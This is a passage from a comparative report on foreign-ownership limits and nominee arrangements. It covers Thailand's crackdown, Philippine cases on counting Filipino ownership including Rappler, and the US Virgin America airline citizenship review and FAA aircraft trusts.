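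These counts end at referral, when police and prosecutors take over, and the number of prosecutions is much harder to establish. ПРАЙМ reports that dozens of foreigners have been arrested over the past year and hundreds more are under suspicion. RYT9's *เปิดปฏิบัติการปูพรมตรวจนอมินี* reports that a joint operation in Phuket and Krabi identified 66 suspected nominee companies in June. Rattanarojmongkol points out that the China Railway conviction came from a case that prosecutors had already brought because of the collapse. The conviction therefore gives little indication of how many of the 2,236 special referrals will reach a court.

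The department is also examining whether 6,551 openly majority-foreign companies, which need no nominees, are running restricted businesses without a licence.

### Companies that start out wholly Thai

The January and April checks applied to companies that had a foreign shareholder or director when they registered. Some applicants responded by registering companies with only Thai shareholders and directors, then adding foreigners a few months later.

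Landholding companies had already been doing something similar. Once the Lands Department had checked that a company was Thai and let it buy a plot, the foreigner replaced the directors and shareholders, as MGR Online's *กรมพัฒน์ผนึกกรมที่ดิน จัดการต่างชาติถือครองที่ดิน-อสังหาริมทรัพย์* (2026) describes. Since August the registry has printed a notice on every copy of a shareholder list it supplies, stating that the registrar only files the list the directors send in and does not certify that it is true. The register that the company itself keeps is better evidence in law.

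The August order and a planned data link with the Lands Department should make later changes easier to catch. They would not catch a company that never puts a foreigner on any document. Its Thai shareholders and Thai director could run it on a foreigner's instructions under a side agreement. The foreigner would take a greater risk, since he would have no shares and no authority to sign at the bank, and he could hardly ask a Thai court to enforce the agreement.

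Other applicants used borrowed addresses. In August officials in Sakon Nakhon, a north-eastern province, found 35 companies with only Chinese shareholders registered at villagers' homes. The Thaiger's *Broker sold villagers' IDs to register 35 Chinese nominee firms* reports that a broker allegedly paid residents 500 to 1,000 baht for copies of their identity and house papers and sold each set for 1,500 baht. Officials had no Thai shareholders' bank statements to check. They are also reviewing 14 companies there with only Thai shareholders, to see whether any of those shareholders are nominees.

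### Suspicion of naturalised citizens

A foreigner who becomes a Thai citizen can own a restricted business outright. In the summer of 2026 the department was watching two naturalised citizens who held more than half of a company whose other shareholders were foreign. Poonpong said such companies look Thai at first glance but are entirely foreign-held.

In November the department extended the search to naturalised citizens. According to Rattanarojmongkol, it used the first digit of identity numbers to find 12,421 of them with positions in 16,504 active companies, and flagged 1,932 of the companies as high-risk. The deputy interior minister has ordered a review of the citizenship rules, including a proposal to raise the investment required for naturalisation from 10 million to 100 million baht. On 25 November Anutin said naturalised offenders could lose their citizenship.

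Officials have some reason to look at naturalised citizens, who can hold shares for former compatriots as easily as anyone else. If citizenship costs less than a licence, some people will apply for it for that reason. But a naturalised citizen who invests his own money is not a nominee. Under the Act he is Thai, and his company is Thai if he holds more than half of it. When Poonpong called such companies foreign-held, he applied a test of origin that is not in the Act.

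The penalties are unequal too. A Thai by birth who acts as a nominee risks prison and a fine, whereas a naturalised Thai who does the same may also lose his nationality. Rattanarojmongkol remarks that no major outlet has asked whether it is fair to treat naturalised Thais as a risk category. The department could avoid most of the unfairness by checking whether every shareholder, naturalised or not, paid with his own money and keeps the profits.

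### What the fall in registrations shows

The department's main evidence that the campaign works is a fall in new "nominee-risk" companies compared with the same period a year earlier. In mid-March it claimed a fall of 66%, but the figure for January to March as a whole was 51%. The fall was 65% for April and May, and Rattanarojmongkol gives 77% for August to October, when 643 such companies registered. The first-quarter figure may be lower because applicants rushed to register before the April rules, despite government warnings not to.

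The fall is too large for a weak economy to explain, because registrations of all new companies fell by only 2.5% in the first quarter. People who would have registered a company with minority foreign shareholders stopped doing so once they had to show bank statements.

It is less clear who stopped registering. The department's half-year figures counted any new company with a foreign stake below 50% as "at risk", including genuine joint ventures. Suppose 1,000 such companies registered in a period before the checks, 600 with nominees and 400 without. After a fall of 77%, 230 remain. If all 230 are genuine, the checks deterred every nominee company and 170 genuine ones. If all 230 use nominees, the checks deterred only 370 nominee companies and every genuine one.

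The figures also do not show what happened to the people who stayed away. Those who instead registered a wholly Thai company dropped out of the count but kept the business, so the falls before August are the least reliable. A few may no longer need a Thai majority, because in late August the government exempted some activities, including certain telecommunications and derivatives businesses, from the licence requirement.

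Some foreign investors may have applied for permission instead. The state approved 971 foreign businesses from January to September 2026, up 26%, or about 200, from a year earlier, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand welcomes 971 foreign firms amid nominee crackdown* (2026). The 77% fall to 643 implies that about 2,150 fewer minority-foreign companies registered in just three months. Even if every extra approval had gone to someone who would otherwise have used nominees, the approvals would explain only a small part of that fall.

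The fall also gives no information about companies that registered before 2026, and officials still have to find out who controls those. On 19 October Anutin ordered investigators to look past the names on title deeds and company records, identify who controls the land and receives the income from it, and reach conclusions in high-risk cases by December, as The Thaiger's *Thailand sets December deadline for nominee land investigations* (2026) reports. Owners must sell land they hold unlawfully, and officials are to check whether the buyers are nominees too.

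## The Philippines: counting Filipino ownership through layers of companies

In the sale of Shin Corporation, Thai officials had to decide whether Kularb Kaew, a company that held shares in another company, was itself Thai. The same question often comes up in the Philippines, where the constitution sets the ownership limits and much of the stock counted as Filipino in restricted businesses belongs to companies rather than people.

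The 1987 constitution reserves several kinds of business for Filipino citizens and for companies in which citizens own at least 60% of the capital. This 60–40 rule covers public utilities, mining and other uses of natural resources, landowning and most schools. Foreigners may sit on a public utility's board only in proportion to their share of its capital, and all its executives must be citizens. In advertising, citizens must own at least 70% of a company's capital. In mass media, they must own and manage the whole company.

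The Anti-Dummy Law of 1936 backs these limits with criminal penalties. A citizen who lets someone use his name or citizenship to evade them commits a crime, and so does the foreigner who profits. Both face five to fifteen years in prison, compared with a maximum of three in Thailand. The law also forbids foreigners to intervene in the "management, operation, administration, or control" of a reserved business, according to ABS-CBN News' *Pasig court clears Ressa, Rappler execs in Anti-Dummy Law case*. They may, however, hold board seats in proportion to the shares they are allowed to own.

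### Which shares count

For more than 75 years no court had defined "capital". The definition mattered most to the Philippine Long Distance Telephone Company (PLDT), which had issued common shares that carried votes for the board and preferred shares that did not. It had sold many of the preferred shares to its telephone subscribers under an investment plan that promised a fixed return.

In 2007 the government sold a 46.125% stake in a holding company that owned about 13.8% of PLDT's common shares. The stake had been part of Ferdinand Marcos's illicit wealth. An affiliate of First Pacific, a Hong Kong investment group, bought it for about $510 million. Wilson Gamboa, a PLDT shareholder, asked the Supreme Court to stop the sale. Justice Antonio Carpio (2011), in *Wilson P. Gamboa vs. Finance Secretary Margarito B. Teves*, records Gamboa's claim that the sale would raise First Pacific's holding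 from 30.7% to 37% of the common shares, and that foreigners together would own about 81.47% of them.

The court used a lower figure for foreign ownership of the common shares, 64.27%, which was still far above the 40% limit. Preferred shares made up 77.85% of the authorised capital, and Filipinos owned 99.44% of them, but each earned a seventieth of the dividend on a common share. If PLDT had 100 shares, roughly 78 would be preferred and 22 common. Foreigners would own 14 of the common shares, which would give them 14% of the capital and 64% of the votes.

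In June 2011 the Supreme Court of the Philippines ruled that "capital" meant only shares that can vote in the election of directors, and ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates Philippine companies, to apply that definition to PLDT. The losing side complained that the court had changed a settled definition after foreigners had invested. In its *Gamboa vs Teves Resolution* of October 2012, the court called this claim an "egregious error", because no court had ever ruled on the point. Investors could fairly answer that the SEC had let them count all shares for years.

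PLDT lowered the foreign share of its votes without any foreigner selling a share. In October 2012 it issued 150 million new preferred shares, this time with votes, to a company owned by its employees' pension fund. By PLDT's count, the foreign share of the votes fell from about 58% to about 35%. The fund got roughly 41% of the votes for one peso per share, when a common share cost more than 2,000 pesos. Those votes belong to Filipinos, but a pension fund tied to the company is unlikely to use them against the people who run it.

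In 2013 the SEC issued Circular No. 8, which requires Filipinos to own at least 60% of the voting shares and at least 60% of all shares. Jose Roy, a lawyer, argued that this was too lenient and that the 60% should apply to each class of shares, as parts of the 2012 resolution suggested. Under the SEC's rule, a company could have 600 voting preferred shares, all owned by Filipinos, and 400 common shares, all owned by foreigners. If each common share earned 70 times the dividend of a preferred share, Filipinos would have 60% of the votes but receive about 2% of the dividends.

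The Supreme Court dismissed Roy's challenge in November 2016, in *Roy vs Herbosa*, and upheld the circular because it followed the definition in the 2011 ruling. Carpio, who had written that ruling, dissented.

### Two ways of counting through a company

After deciding which shares count, officials have to determine who owns them. Suppose foreigners directly own 40% of a mining company and a holding company owns the other 60%. The holding company is 60% Filipino-owned and 40% foreign-owned.

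If Filipinos own 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of a mine, and foreigners own the rest of both, the mine's eligibility depends on the test used. The Philippine "control test" treats the holding company as wholly Filipino because it meets the 60% threshold, so the mine counts as 60% Filipino and qualifies. The "grandfather rule" looks through the holding company to its owners. Filipinos then own 60% of 60% of the mine, or 36%, and foreigners own the other 64%, so the mine does not qualify. Adding another holding company of the same kind would reduce the Filipino share to 21.6%.

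| Holding companies between Filipino citizens and the mine | Filipino share under the control test | Filipino share under the grandfather rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| One | 60% | 36% |
| Two | 60% | 21.6% |
| Three | 60% | 12.96% |

The name "control test" is misleading, because officials apply the test by reading share registers and never ask who actually makes the decisions. The grandfather rule is stricter, but it only requires officials to read more registers.

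The control test is easier to defend than it looks from the table. In the one-layer example, the Filipinos who own 60% of the holding company can choose its board, and that board can cast 60% of the votes in the mine. If those Filipinos are independent and act together, they control the mine even though they receive only 36% of its profits. Justice Marvic Leonen (2014) defended the test in his dissent in *Narra Nickel Mining and Development Corp. v. Redmont Consolidated Mines*. He argued that the grandfather rule has no statutory basis, whereas Congress had written the control test into the Foreign Investments Act, and that unpredictable rules drive investors away.

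Supporters of the grandfather rule point to the records of the commission that drafted the constitution. When a member asked whether the committee had adopted the rule for cases in which one 60–40 company invests in another, the answer was yes. Leonen objected that an exchange between two members does not bind a court when the constitution does not mention the rule. A practical argument for the rule is that in many 60–40 companies, several people share the Filipino 60%, while one foreigner holds the other 40%, supplies the money and expertise, and may well control the company's decisions.

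Officials have changed their minds about which method to use. The SEC says it consistently applied the grandfather rule before the 1990s. In 1988 the justice department used it to disqualify a company that wanted to invest in real estate. A 60% Filipino company owned 70% of the applicant and foreigners owned the rest, so the Filipino share came to 42%. The SEC later preferred the control test, then returned to the grandfather rule in mining cases in 2010.

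### When doubt triggers the stricter count

The Supreme Court decided how the two methods fit together in a dispute over mining rights in Palawan. Three companies, Narra, Tesoro and McArthur, had applied for production-sharing agreements, which let a company mine for a share of the output and are open only to companies that are 60% Filipino. Redmont, which wanted to explore the same areas, objected that the three were fronts for MBMI, a Canadian mining firm. The court ruled for Redmont in April 2014 and rejected a final appeal in January 2015. Justice Presbitero Velasco (2015) sets out the ownership of each company in *Narra Nickel Mining and Development Corp. v. Redmont Consolidated Mines Corp*.

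Tesoro and Sara Marie each had 10,000 shares, and both passed the control test. In Tesoro, MBMI owned 3,998 shares and Sara Marie, a Filipino company, owned 5,997. Two foreigners and three Filipinos held one share each, which brought the Filipino total to exactly 6,000. In Sara Marie, MBMI owned 3,331 shares and Olympic, another Filipino company, owned 6,663.

But Olympic had paid nothing for its shares in Sara Marie. MBMI had paid 2,794,000 of the 2,800,000 pesos that shareholders had put into Sara Marie. It had also paid for its own shares in Tesoro, so nearly all the money in both companies was Canadian. McArthur had the same structure under a different holding company, and Narra's was very similar.

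The court held that officials must apply the control test first. If a company fails, it is foreign and the inquiry ends. If it passes, it is Filipino unless there is doubt about who really controls and benefits from it. In that case, it must also pass the grandfather rule.

Velasco took the signs that Filipino ownership is in doubt from a 1984 justice department opinion on "dummies", the local word for nominees. The signs are that foreign investors provide practically all the money, provide practically all the technology, or manage the company and prepare its feasibility studies despite being minority shareholders. Thailand checks bank statements for the first sign when a company registers, whereas in the Palawan case the evidence came out because a rival looked for it.

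The SEC had found another sign in 2010, in the case of Linear Works, a property developer. Japanese investors owned only 26.41% of the shares, but their shares had a higher par value and cost more than the Filipinos' shares, which carried the same rights. The SEC thought no reasonable investor would accept those terms, so it suspected a secret agreement and told its staff to investigate.

In the grandfather calculation for Tesoro, Filipinos held 66.67% of Sara Marie, counting a few single shares, and Sara Marie held 59.97% of Tesoro. Multiplying the two gives 39.98%, and Tesoro's three individual Filipino shareholders bring the total to 40.01%. McArthur had the same result, and Velasco puts Narra at 39.64%. All three companies were disqualified.

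The court was suspicious because Olympic had paid nothing for its shares in Sara Marie, but the calculation still credits Olympic with two-thirds of that company. If the court had ignored Olympic's shares, Tesoro would have been less than 1% Filipino. If MBMI had paid for all of Sara Marie's shares and put them in Olympic's name, Tesoro would have been exactly 60% Filipino under the grandfather rule. The court could still have ruled that Olympic was not the beneficial owner, but it would have needed evidence of the arrangement between Olympic and MBMI, which the calculation does not provide.

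A similar gap appears in a 2010 SEC opinion that Velasco quotes. It concerned a mine whose top-level Filipino shareholders were, according to the person asking for advice, nominees controlled by the foreign investor. The SEC still treated their shares as Filipino and calculated a Filipino stake of 12.96%, though the true stake was zero if they really were nominees. The calculation itself also looks wrong, since the three layers described in the quoted passage would give 21.6%.

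Tracing owners through many layers also takes time, and the companies argued that it could go on forever. Velasco answered that a 1977 SEC memorandum had suggested stopping after two levels for listed companies and three for others. Those limits keep the work manageable, but a careful lawyer can also use them to work out how many layers to add.

Leonen approved of the order in which the court applied the tests but dissented from the outcome. He argued that the government's mining arbitrators had no authority to decide a company's nationality, and that Redmont had abused the process by pursuing the same complaint in several places at once. As in Canada's Globalive case, a competitor had the strongest reason to examine the contracts and the most to gain from a finding of foreign control.

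The three mining companies also argued that MBMI had since sold its shares to a Filipino company. The court said it could not verify the sale in that kind of appeal, and that a sale would not undo an earlier violation.

### What Congress opened

In 2022, eleven years after the PLDT ruling, Congress took telephone companies out of the 60–40 rule by narrowing the definition of "public utility". It could do this with an ordinary law because the constitution does not define the term. The term now covers only electricity transmission and distribution, petroleum pipelines, water and sewage pipelines, seaports and public utility vehicles. Foreigners may now own all of an airline, a railway or a toll road.

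Telecommunications companies still have a looser limit because they count as critical infrastructure. Foreign nationals may own no more than 50% of one unless their own country gives Filipinos similar rights. The law also bars companies owned by foreign states from making new investments in public utilities and critical infrastructure. A separate law of December 2021 cut the minimum capital for foreign retailers to 25 million pesos.

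Congress cannot open mining, land or the media in the same way, because the constitution restricts them by name. In 2024 the House of Representatives approved constitutional amendments that would have let Congress relax the limits on utilities, schools and advertising, but the Senate did not pass them. The amendments would have kept the ban on foreign ownership of mass media, which led to the country's most disputed enforcement case.

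### Rappler and the veto clause

Rappler is a Philippine news website led by the journalist Maria Ressa. It reported critically on President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs, in which thousands of people died. Rappler Holdings owns 98.77% of the website, according to the fact-checking group VERA Files. In 2015 Rappler Holdings sold 7,217,257 Philippine Depositary Receipts to Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar.

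A depositary receipt gives its holder the financial return on a share but not ownership of it. The issuer remains the registered shareholder and keeps the vote. The holder may exchange the receipt for the share only if the law allows the holder to own that share, and a foreigner may not own shares in a Philippine media company. The country's two largest broadcasters, ABS-CBN and GMA, raised money with such receipts, and the SEC allowed it.

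Omidyar's receipts carried an extra promise that Rappler Holdings would not change the company's articles of incorporation without discussing it with the receipt holders and getting approval from the holders of two-thirds of the receipts. *Stand by Rappler, stay tuned*, from the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ), quotes the clause. Minority investors often ask for such a veto because they do not want the company to change its basic rules after they have invested.

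On 11 January 2018 the SEC declared the receipts void and revoked both companies' registrations, which would have closed Rappler. It held that in mass media "anything more than exactly zero percent foreign control is a violation", as Inquirer's *SEC orders Rappler to shut down* reports. It said the broadcasters' receipts were different because only Omidyar's contained the clause, according to BusinessMirror's *SEC on Rappler case*.

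Omidyar gave its receipts to 14 Rappler managers the next month. In July 2018 the Court of Appeals agreed with the SEC that the clause had given Omidyar "some foreign control", because Rappler Holdings had to share its voting power, as Inquirer's *Rappler was not fully Filipino owned* reports. But the court told the SEC to consider whether the donation had solved the problem. In 2022 the SEC decided that it had not and upheld the closure. Rappler continued to publish while it appealed.

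Another division of the same court overturned the closure on 23 July 2024. According to Rappler's own report, the judges found that Rappler Holdings had always owned the shares and that Omidyar could never have exchanged its receipts for them. They also held that the donation had removed any violation and that the SEC had refused to let the company submit evidence about it. They ordered the SEC to restore the registrations.

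The first of these reasons is weaker than the others. The SEC's complaint in 2018 was mainly about control, and Rappler Holdings could have given away a veto while still owning every share. The reasoning on the donation is also in tension with the Palawan case, in which the Supreme Court said that a later sale did not undo an earlier violation. The situations differ, though, because Narra and the others were asking for a right reserved to Filipinos, while the SEC was dissolving a working company over a clause that no longer had a foreign beneficiary.

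Prosecutors had also charged Ressa and five other executives and former directors under the Anti-Dummy Law. In June 2025 a court in Pasig dismissed the case without requiring the defence to present evidence. ABS-CBN News reports that the judge called the prosecution's evidence "grossly insufficient" because it did not show what each of the accused had done or how the receipts gave Omidyar a role in the business.

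### A real limit or a pretext?

After the 2018 ruling, Duterte's spokesman, Harry Roque, said the case concerned the SEC's regulatory powers, not press freedom, according to ABS-CBN News' *Palace welcomes CA decision on Rappler*. His argument has some merit. The constitution bars foreign ownership of the media, the clause did give a foreign firm a veto, and three appeal judges with no obvious bias against Rappler thought the clause went too far.

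Press-freedom groups saw the case as punishment. IPI (2025), an international association of editors and journalists, called the legal attacks on Ressa and Rappler "baseless" and part of years of harassment. According to Inquirer's *Rappler wins appeal vs SEC shutdown order* (2024), Rappler and Ressa faced at least nine indictments after angering Duterte, who called the site a "fake news outlet" the day after the SEC announced its order and soon barred its reporters from his events. The court concluded in 2024 that the SEC had singled Rappler out for worse treatment.

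The penalty is better evidence for this second reading than the finding of a violation. The SEC could have voided the clause and given Rappler time to correct its papers, but it chose to close the company and stood by that choice for four years after the foreign investor had left. ABS-CBN and GMA kept their depositary receipts, but this is weaker evidence because theirs lacked the clause.

The SEC had treated ABS-CBN's receipts as acceptable when it contrasted them with Rappler's. But in February 2020, after Duterte had repeatedly threatened to block the renewal of ABS-CBN's broadcasting franchise, his solicitor general asked the Supreme Court to cancel the franchise, partly on the ground that the receipts gave foreigners an illegal stake. The court dismissed the petition as moot when the franchise expired, and a House committee refused to renew it that July.

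A standard of zero foreign control makes selective enforcement easy. Lenders, landlords and technology suppliers all put conditions in their contracts, and a bank that must approve changes to a company's articles has the same kind of veto as Omidyar. If every such condition set by a foreigner counts as control, many media companies are in breach at any given time, and officials can choose which ones to pursue. A formal test would have missed Omidyar's veto, but it would also have given the SEC much less to use against a newsroom the president disliked.

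Rappler was still publishing in October 2026, when it linked Vice President Sara Duterte, the former president's daughter, to a company that runs Jollibee fast-food restaurants. She denied owning any franchise. SunStar's *VP Sara denies Jollibee franchise ownership; Rappler stands by report* quotes her objection that "investing in a company does not automatically equate to owning the company", an argument close to the one Rappler had made about Omidyar.

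## American airlines: a rule that counts shares and officers and also asks who decides

In the Philippines, officials look behind the share count only when something makes them doubt it. American officials do so whenever a company applies to become an airline. The Department of Transportation may license only a "citizen of the United States". Under the U.S. Code, a company organised in the country is a citizen if it meets four conditions:

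- its president is a US citizen;
- at least two-thirds of its directors and other managing officers are US citizens;
- US citizens own or control at least 75% of its voting interest;
- US citizens have actual control of it.

The definition combines quotas for offices and ownership with a test of actual control. Congress added that test to the statute in 2003, after the department had applied it for years. The wording was the same in April 2026 as when the department decided its best-known citizenship case, Virgin America, in 2006 and 2007. Foreigners are also limited to 49% of an airline's total equity, according to Travel Weekly's *DOT ruling says Virgin America is a faux American*.

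### Counting votes through investment funds

Investment funds and other companies own much of the stock in American airlines, so the Department of Transportation has to decide whether those owners are American. Its *Order to Show Cause* (2006), the department's first ruling on Virgin America, describes two methods. Under the traditional method, officials apply the citizenship definition to each layer of ownership in turn and count each owner as either wholly American or wholly foreign. A limited partnership counts as foreign if even one partner is foreign, whereas the Philippine control test ignores a foreign minority of up to 40%.

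The other method, "multiplying out", works like the Philippine grandfather rule. Suppose a partnership of 100 equal partners, one of them foreign, owns 80% of an airline. The whole 80% counts as foreign under the traditional method, but 79.2% of the airline counts as American under multiplying out. Tracing the owners is therefore more lenient than the alternative in the United States, but stricter in the Philippines. The department had allowed multiplying out, most recently for Hawaiian Airlines, only when the foreign investors were passive and each held a very small interest.

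### What counts as control

To judge actual control, the department asks whether a foreigner has a "substantial ability to influence" the airline's activities. As in Canada, it considers all the circumstances together. Earlier cases give some idea of what it looks for.

Buy-out terms can be a sign of control. In a 1993 case against Wrangler Aviation, the Department of Transportation objected that investors from Singapore could buy out the American shareholder at set intervals, which let them choose who owned the airline. A foreign loan by itself is a weaker sign of control. When a group of investors bought Northwest Airlines in 1989, the department accepted that a large foreign debt was not a problem if the lender had only the most basic protections.

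An airline also does not become foreign by depending on a foreign customer. ASTAR flew cargo for the DHL delivery network, and objectors said that DHL controlled it. The Department of Transportation's *Order 2004-5-10* (2004) let stand a judge's finding that ASTAR was a US citizen.

### Virgin America's first structure

Virgin Group, the British conglomerate founded by Richard Branson, wanted a low-fare airline inside the United States. It set up a Delaware company in January 2004, wrote the business plan, hired the managers and ordered the aircraft. In April 2004 Branson appointed Frederick Reid, an American, as chief executive. Virgin then looked for American investors and found them in November 2005. The airline, Virgin America, applied for its certificate the next month.

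The American investors held their shares in the airline through a company called VAI Partners. Two investment firms, Cyrus and Black Canyon, owned about 94% of VAI. Carola, a Virgin company, and two British executives from Virgin held the rest of the airline's shares.

The votes were carefully calculated to give VAI 851,853 and the Virgin side 283,951, exactly 75% and 25%. One executive, Frances Farrow, owned 100 shares with 1,545.43 votes each, which gave her 13.6% of the votes at the time. VAI chose six of the nine voting directors, exactly two-thirds, and Virgin chose the other three. Reid sat on the board without a vote.

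Virgin would supply half of the $177.3 million in the financing plan but hold only a quarter of the votes. It would pay $29.8 million for shares and lend $58.6 million, while VAI would pay $88.9 million for shares. Until the department approved the airline, the American investors had put in only $10 million.

### Why the department refused

On 27 December 2006 the department proposed to reject the application. Virgin America had met the quota for officers and directors, since Reid and most of the others were American. Three of the senior managers were Canadian, which the quota allowed.

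Virgin America had not met the ownership quota, although its register showed Americans holding exactly 75% of the votes. Cyrus and Black Canyon had raised most of their money through Cayman Islands funds and partnerships with foreign partners, so both counted as foreign under the traditional method. VAI and its 75% of the votes therefore counted as foreign too. The department would not calculate the American share by multiplying the percentages at each layer of ownership, because Virgin Group was neither a passive investor nor a small one.

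This part of the ruling had little to do with Branson. The foreigners in the funds were ordinary investors, and the department did not suggest that they wanted to run an airline. It raised its concern with Virgin under actual control, and gave five reasons for it.

Virgin had created the airline and chosen its chief executive and most of his team. The airline still relied on contracts that Virgin had negotiated, including aircraft leases that the new investors apparently could not change much by themselves. Virgin's loans kept the airline running and gave Virgin vetoes over some decisions. Its brand licence restricted where and how the airline could do business. Several agreements with the shareholders also required Virgin's consent to particular decisions by the airline and by VAI.

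The department also noticed that the American investors carried little risk. They had two "put" options, which let them sell their shares back to Virgin. According to Virgin America, one applied if the department had not granted the certificate within 18 months of the application, and the other applied until 15 months after the first flight if the airline failed certain investment tests. American Airlines said that Virgin would have to pay the investors their original price plus 8% interest.

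An investor with such an option is in some ways more like a lender than an owner. Unlike Ms Tamm in the ferry example, the American funds would invest their own money, but for the first year or so they could hope to get it back from Virgin if things went badly. The department thought they might have joined the deal to create "an impression of U.S. citizenship".

### What Virgin had to give up

Virgin America disputed most of this but offered to change nearly everything. The Department of Transportation's *Order to Show Cause* (2007), published in March, accepted the offer and added conditions.

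| Source of influence | First structure | Condition for approval |
|---|---|---|
| American funds | Included foreign investors | Foreign investors get no part of the airline investment |
| Virgin's 25% of the votes | Virgin votes them | An independent trustee votes them |
| Board | Virgin picks three directors | Virgin picks two, and none on the pay committee |
| Consent rights | Virgin can block contracts, spending and other decisions | Most disappear, and the trustee holds the rest |
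| Loans | Terms restrict the airline's business | Those terms go, and the airline reports new Virgin loans in advance |
| Brand licence | Limits the airline's routes and partners | The airline may do anything without the brand, and pays no royalty on it |
| Chief executive | Chosen by Branson | Replaced by someone with no past link to Virgin |
| Put options | Investors can sell shares back to Virgin | Remain, but the airline must report their use |

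Rival airlines and the pilots' union objected to the trust that was to hold Virgin's shares. In the first draft, Virgin could appoint the trustee and dismiss him at any time, and he had to vote in Virgin's "best economic interests". The union cited an earlier case, Discovery Airways, in which the foreign shareholder came to control the trustee and the department revoked the airline's authority.

The department responded by requiring the American directors to confirm the trustee's appointment or dismissal. If those directors saw a conflict between Virgin and the other shareholders, the trustee had to split Virgin's votes in the same proportions as everyone else's. For example, if the other shareholders voted 60 to 40 to end the brand licence, 60% of Virgin's votes would also be cast for ending it, so Virgin could not change the result.

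The brand licence was harder to neutralise. The airline could now fly under another name, even in competition with Virgin Atlantic, Virgin's transatlantic airline. Delta replied that the airline would practically have to set up a new company to do so, because its whole plan rested on the Virgin name. The department disagreed that the right was worthless, and it removed the royalties that would have made leaving expensive. Delta's objection was still reasonable, since it is much easier to repay a lender than to replace a name. The department left one odd restriction in place, a ban on flying above 85,000 feet, because Virgin was planning suborbital flights.

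Virgin's loans also stayed in place. By January 2007 the company had received $243.3 million, of which Virgin had provided $233.3 million, or 96%, nearly all of it as debt. Delta argued that owing this much to a single foreign group was itself a form of foreign control. The department held that the size of the debt alone did not matter once Virgin had lost the terms that let it interfere. That ruling may have underestimated Virgin's influence, since a company that needs another loan will listen to its only lender whatever the contract says, although the duty to report new loans gave officials a chance to step in.

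The American investors agreed to put in another $30 million, with $20 million as a loan and $10 million for a new class of shares. American Airlines calculated that Virgin America could buy back those shares after six months for about $15 million. It said that only "disinterested" directors could decide to do so, which left the decision to Virgin's two directors because the investors' own directors had an interest. The department agreed with this reading but only required Virgin America to report any such purchase.

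It kept the put options partly because the Americans held them. The foreign investors in Wrangler could force the American out, whereas here the Americans could choose to leave. The difference is real, but an investor with a guaranteed exit has less reason to quarrel with the person who guarantees it. The options were probably the weakest part of the settlement, though they were to expire early in the airline's life.

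### The American chief executive

Reid was a US citizen, and the department counted him as one toward the citizenship quota for officers. Continental Airlines wanted him counted as foreign, arguing that he was "beholden" to Virgin. The department treated his history with Virgin as evidence of foreign control and made his departure a condition of the certificate.

Virgin America said that the American investors had vetted Reid for ten months and then reappointed him, and that the other changes made his removal unnecessary. It asked for at least a year to replace him. The Department of Transportation's *Final Order* (2007) allowed six months, plus three more during which he could advise the company.

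The department did not accuse Reid of taking orders from Branson and said it had no wish to disparage him. It only had to show that his appointment contributed to the overall impression of foreign control, not that he would follow Virgin's wishes, so Reid lost his job because of who had hired him. This standard made it much easier to act against a possible nominee than in a Thai criminal court, where prosecutors have to prove what the shareholders agreed to do.

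The department was more relaxed about naturalised citizens than Thai officials have been. It counted Robert Weatherly, the Canadian head of flight operations, as American once he became a US citizen during the case.

The department issued its final approval on 18 May 2007, three weeks before the 18-month deadline after which the investors could have sold their stakes. The certificate took effect only after Virgin America had delivered signed copies of the new contracts, and flights began in August.

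Virgin America's certificate required it to remain a US citizen at all times. Under Department of Transportation rules, changes such as a new chief executive or a new shareholder with 10% of the votes can reopen the question of an airline's citizenship, according to a notice reproduced in vLex's *Air carrier control*. In January 2010, after another review, the department found that Virgin America was still a US citizen and under American control, according to CAPA's *Virgin America remains a U.S. citizen, DOT finds* (2010).

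### Aircraft registered to a trustee

An aircraft needs its own registration, separate from the airline's certificate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the same department, generally registers only aircraft that belong to US citizens or permanent residents. A foreigner can still have a plane on the American register by transferring the title to an American trustee, often a bank or a specialist company. The trustee registers the plane in its own name and lets the foreigner use it. The trustee is in effect a nominee, and the rules openly allow this arrangement.

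FAA rules require the trustee to swear that it knows of no relationship that gives foreigners more than 25% of the power to influence or limit its decisions. If foreigners can direct or dismiss the trustee, the trust agreement must limit them to 25% of that power. The rules don't limit foreigners' share of the benefit, so one foreigner can be the only beneficiary and fly the plane as he likes under an operating agreement.

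Many of these trusts raise no concerns. American companies use them too, when a foreign president or too many foreign directors would bar them from registering a plane directly. But in March 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FAA relied largely on applicants, including trustees, to certify their own eligibility and did not verify key ownership information. It warned that criminals could use the registry to hide who owns an aircraft, and made 15 recommendations.

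Federal prosecutors in Texas soon pursued such a case. Aircraft Guaranty Corporation had acted as trustee for more than a thousand aircraft, many of them registered to addresses in Onalaska, a small Texas town without an airport. Prosecutors said traffickers had used some of these planes to move cocaine from Latin America. In 2023 a jury convicted the company's owner, Debra Mercer-Erwin, of conspiring to traffic cocaine and launder money, and a judge sentenced her to 16 years in prison.

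The conviction concerned drugs and money, so it is not evidence that the average trustee breaks the 25% limit. But the limit did little to help officials find out who was using the planes. In the Virgin America case, the department read the draft trust agreement, listened to objections and rewrote the terms on dismissing the trustee. The FAA applies a similar rule on foreign influence to a register of around 300,000 aircraft, but it mostly accepts a sworn statement.

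### What case-by-case review costs

The Virgin America review took 17 months from the application to the final order. The company already had 169 employees and nine aircraft when the department first refused its application, but it was not allowed to sell tickets, the Los Angeles Times (2006) reported.

The wait also made the company more dependent on Virgin. The company's American investors would not put in the rest of their money before approval, so Virgin kept lending. The debt had reached about $131.9 million when rivals filed objections in August 2006, and $230 million by the following January. The department then had to decide whether this debt, which its own review had helped to enlarge, was a sign of foreign control.

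Applicants also find it hard to know in advance what will pass. Virgin America's investors said they had copied the structure the department accepted for Hawaiian Airlines. To protect business secrets, the department blacked out the details of the loans and the licence in its first published ruling, so other airlines could not see exactly which terms it objected to. Its March 2007 ruling did describe many of them.

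In May 2006 the Department of Transportation (2006) proposed to refine how it interpreted actual control. In early December it wrote that its historic interpretation "did not serve the public interest well" (Federal Register, *Actual Control of U.S. Air Carriers*, 2006). It withdrew the proposal, which American Airlines attributed to deference to Congress, and less than three weeks later it applied the old interpretation to Virgin America.

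A flexible test can also serve other purposes. US Airways urged the department to be strict because Britain restricted American airlines' access to Heathrow, and argued that the department had previously been lenient toward investors from countries with open aviation treaties. Under that argument, an airline with the same contracts could count as American or foreign depending on trade talks.

As in the Globalive case, competitors did much of the scrutinizing, this time with the unions. Their complaints led to some of the best conditions, including the limits on dismissing the trustee, the ban on royalties for unbranded flights and the removal of Virgin's seat on the pay committee. An official working alone might not have thought of these.

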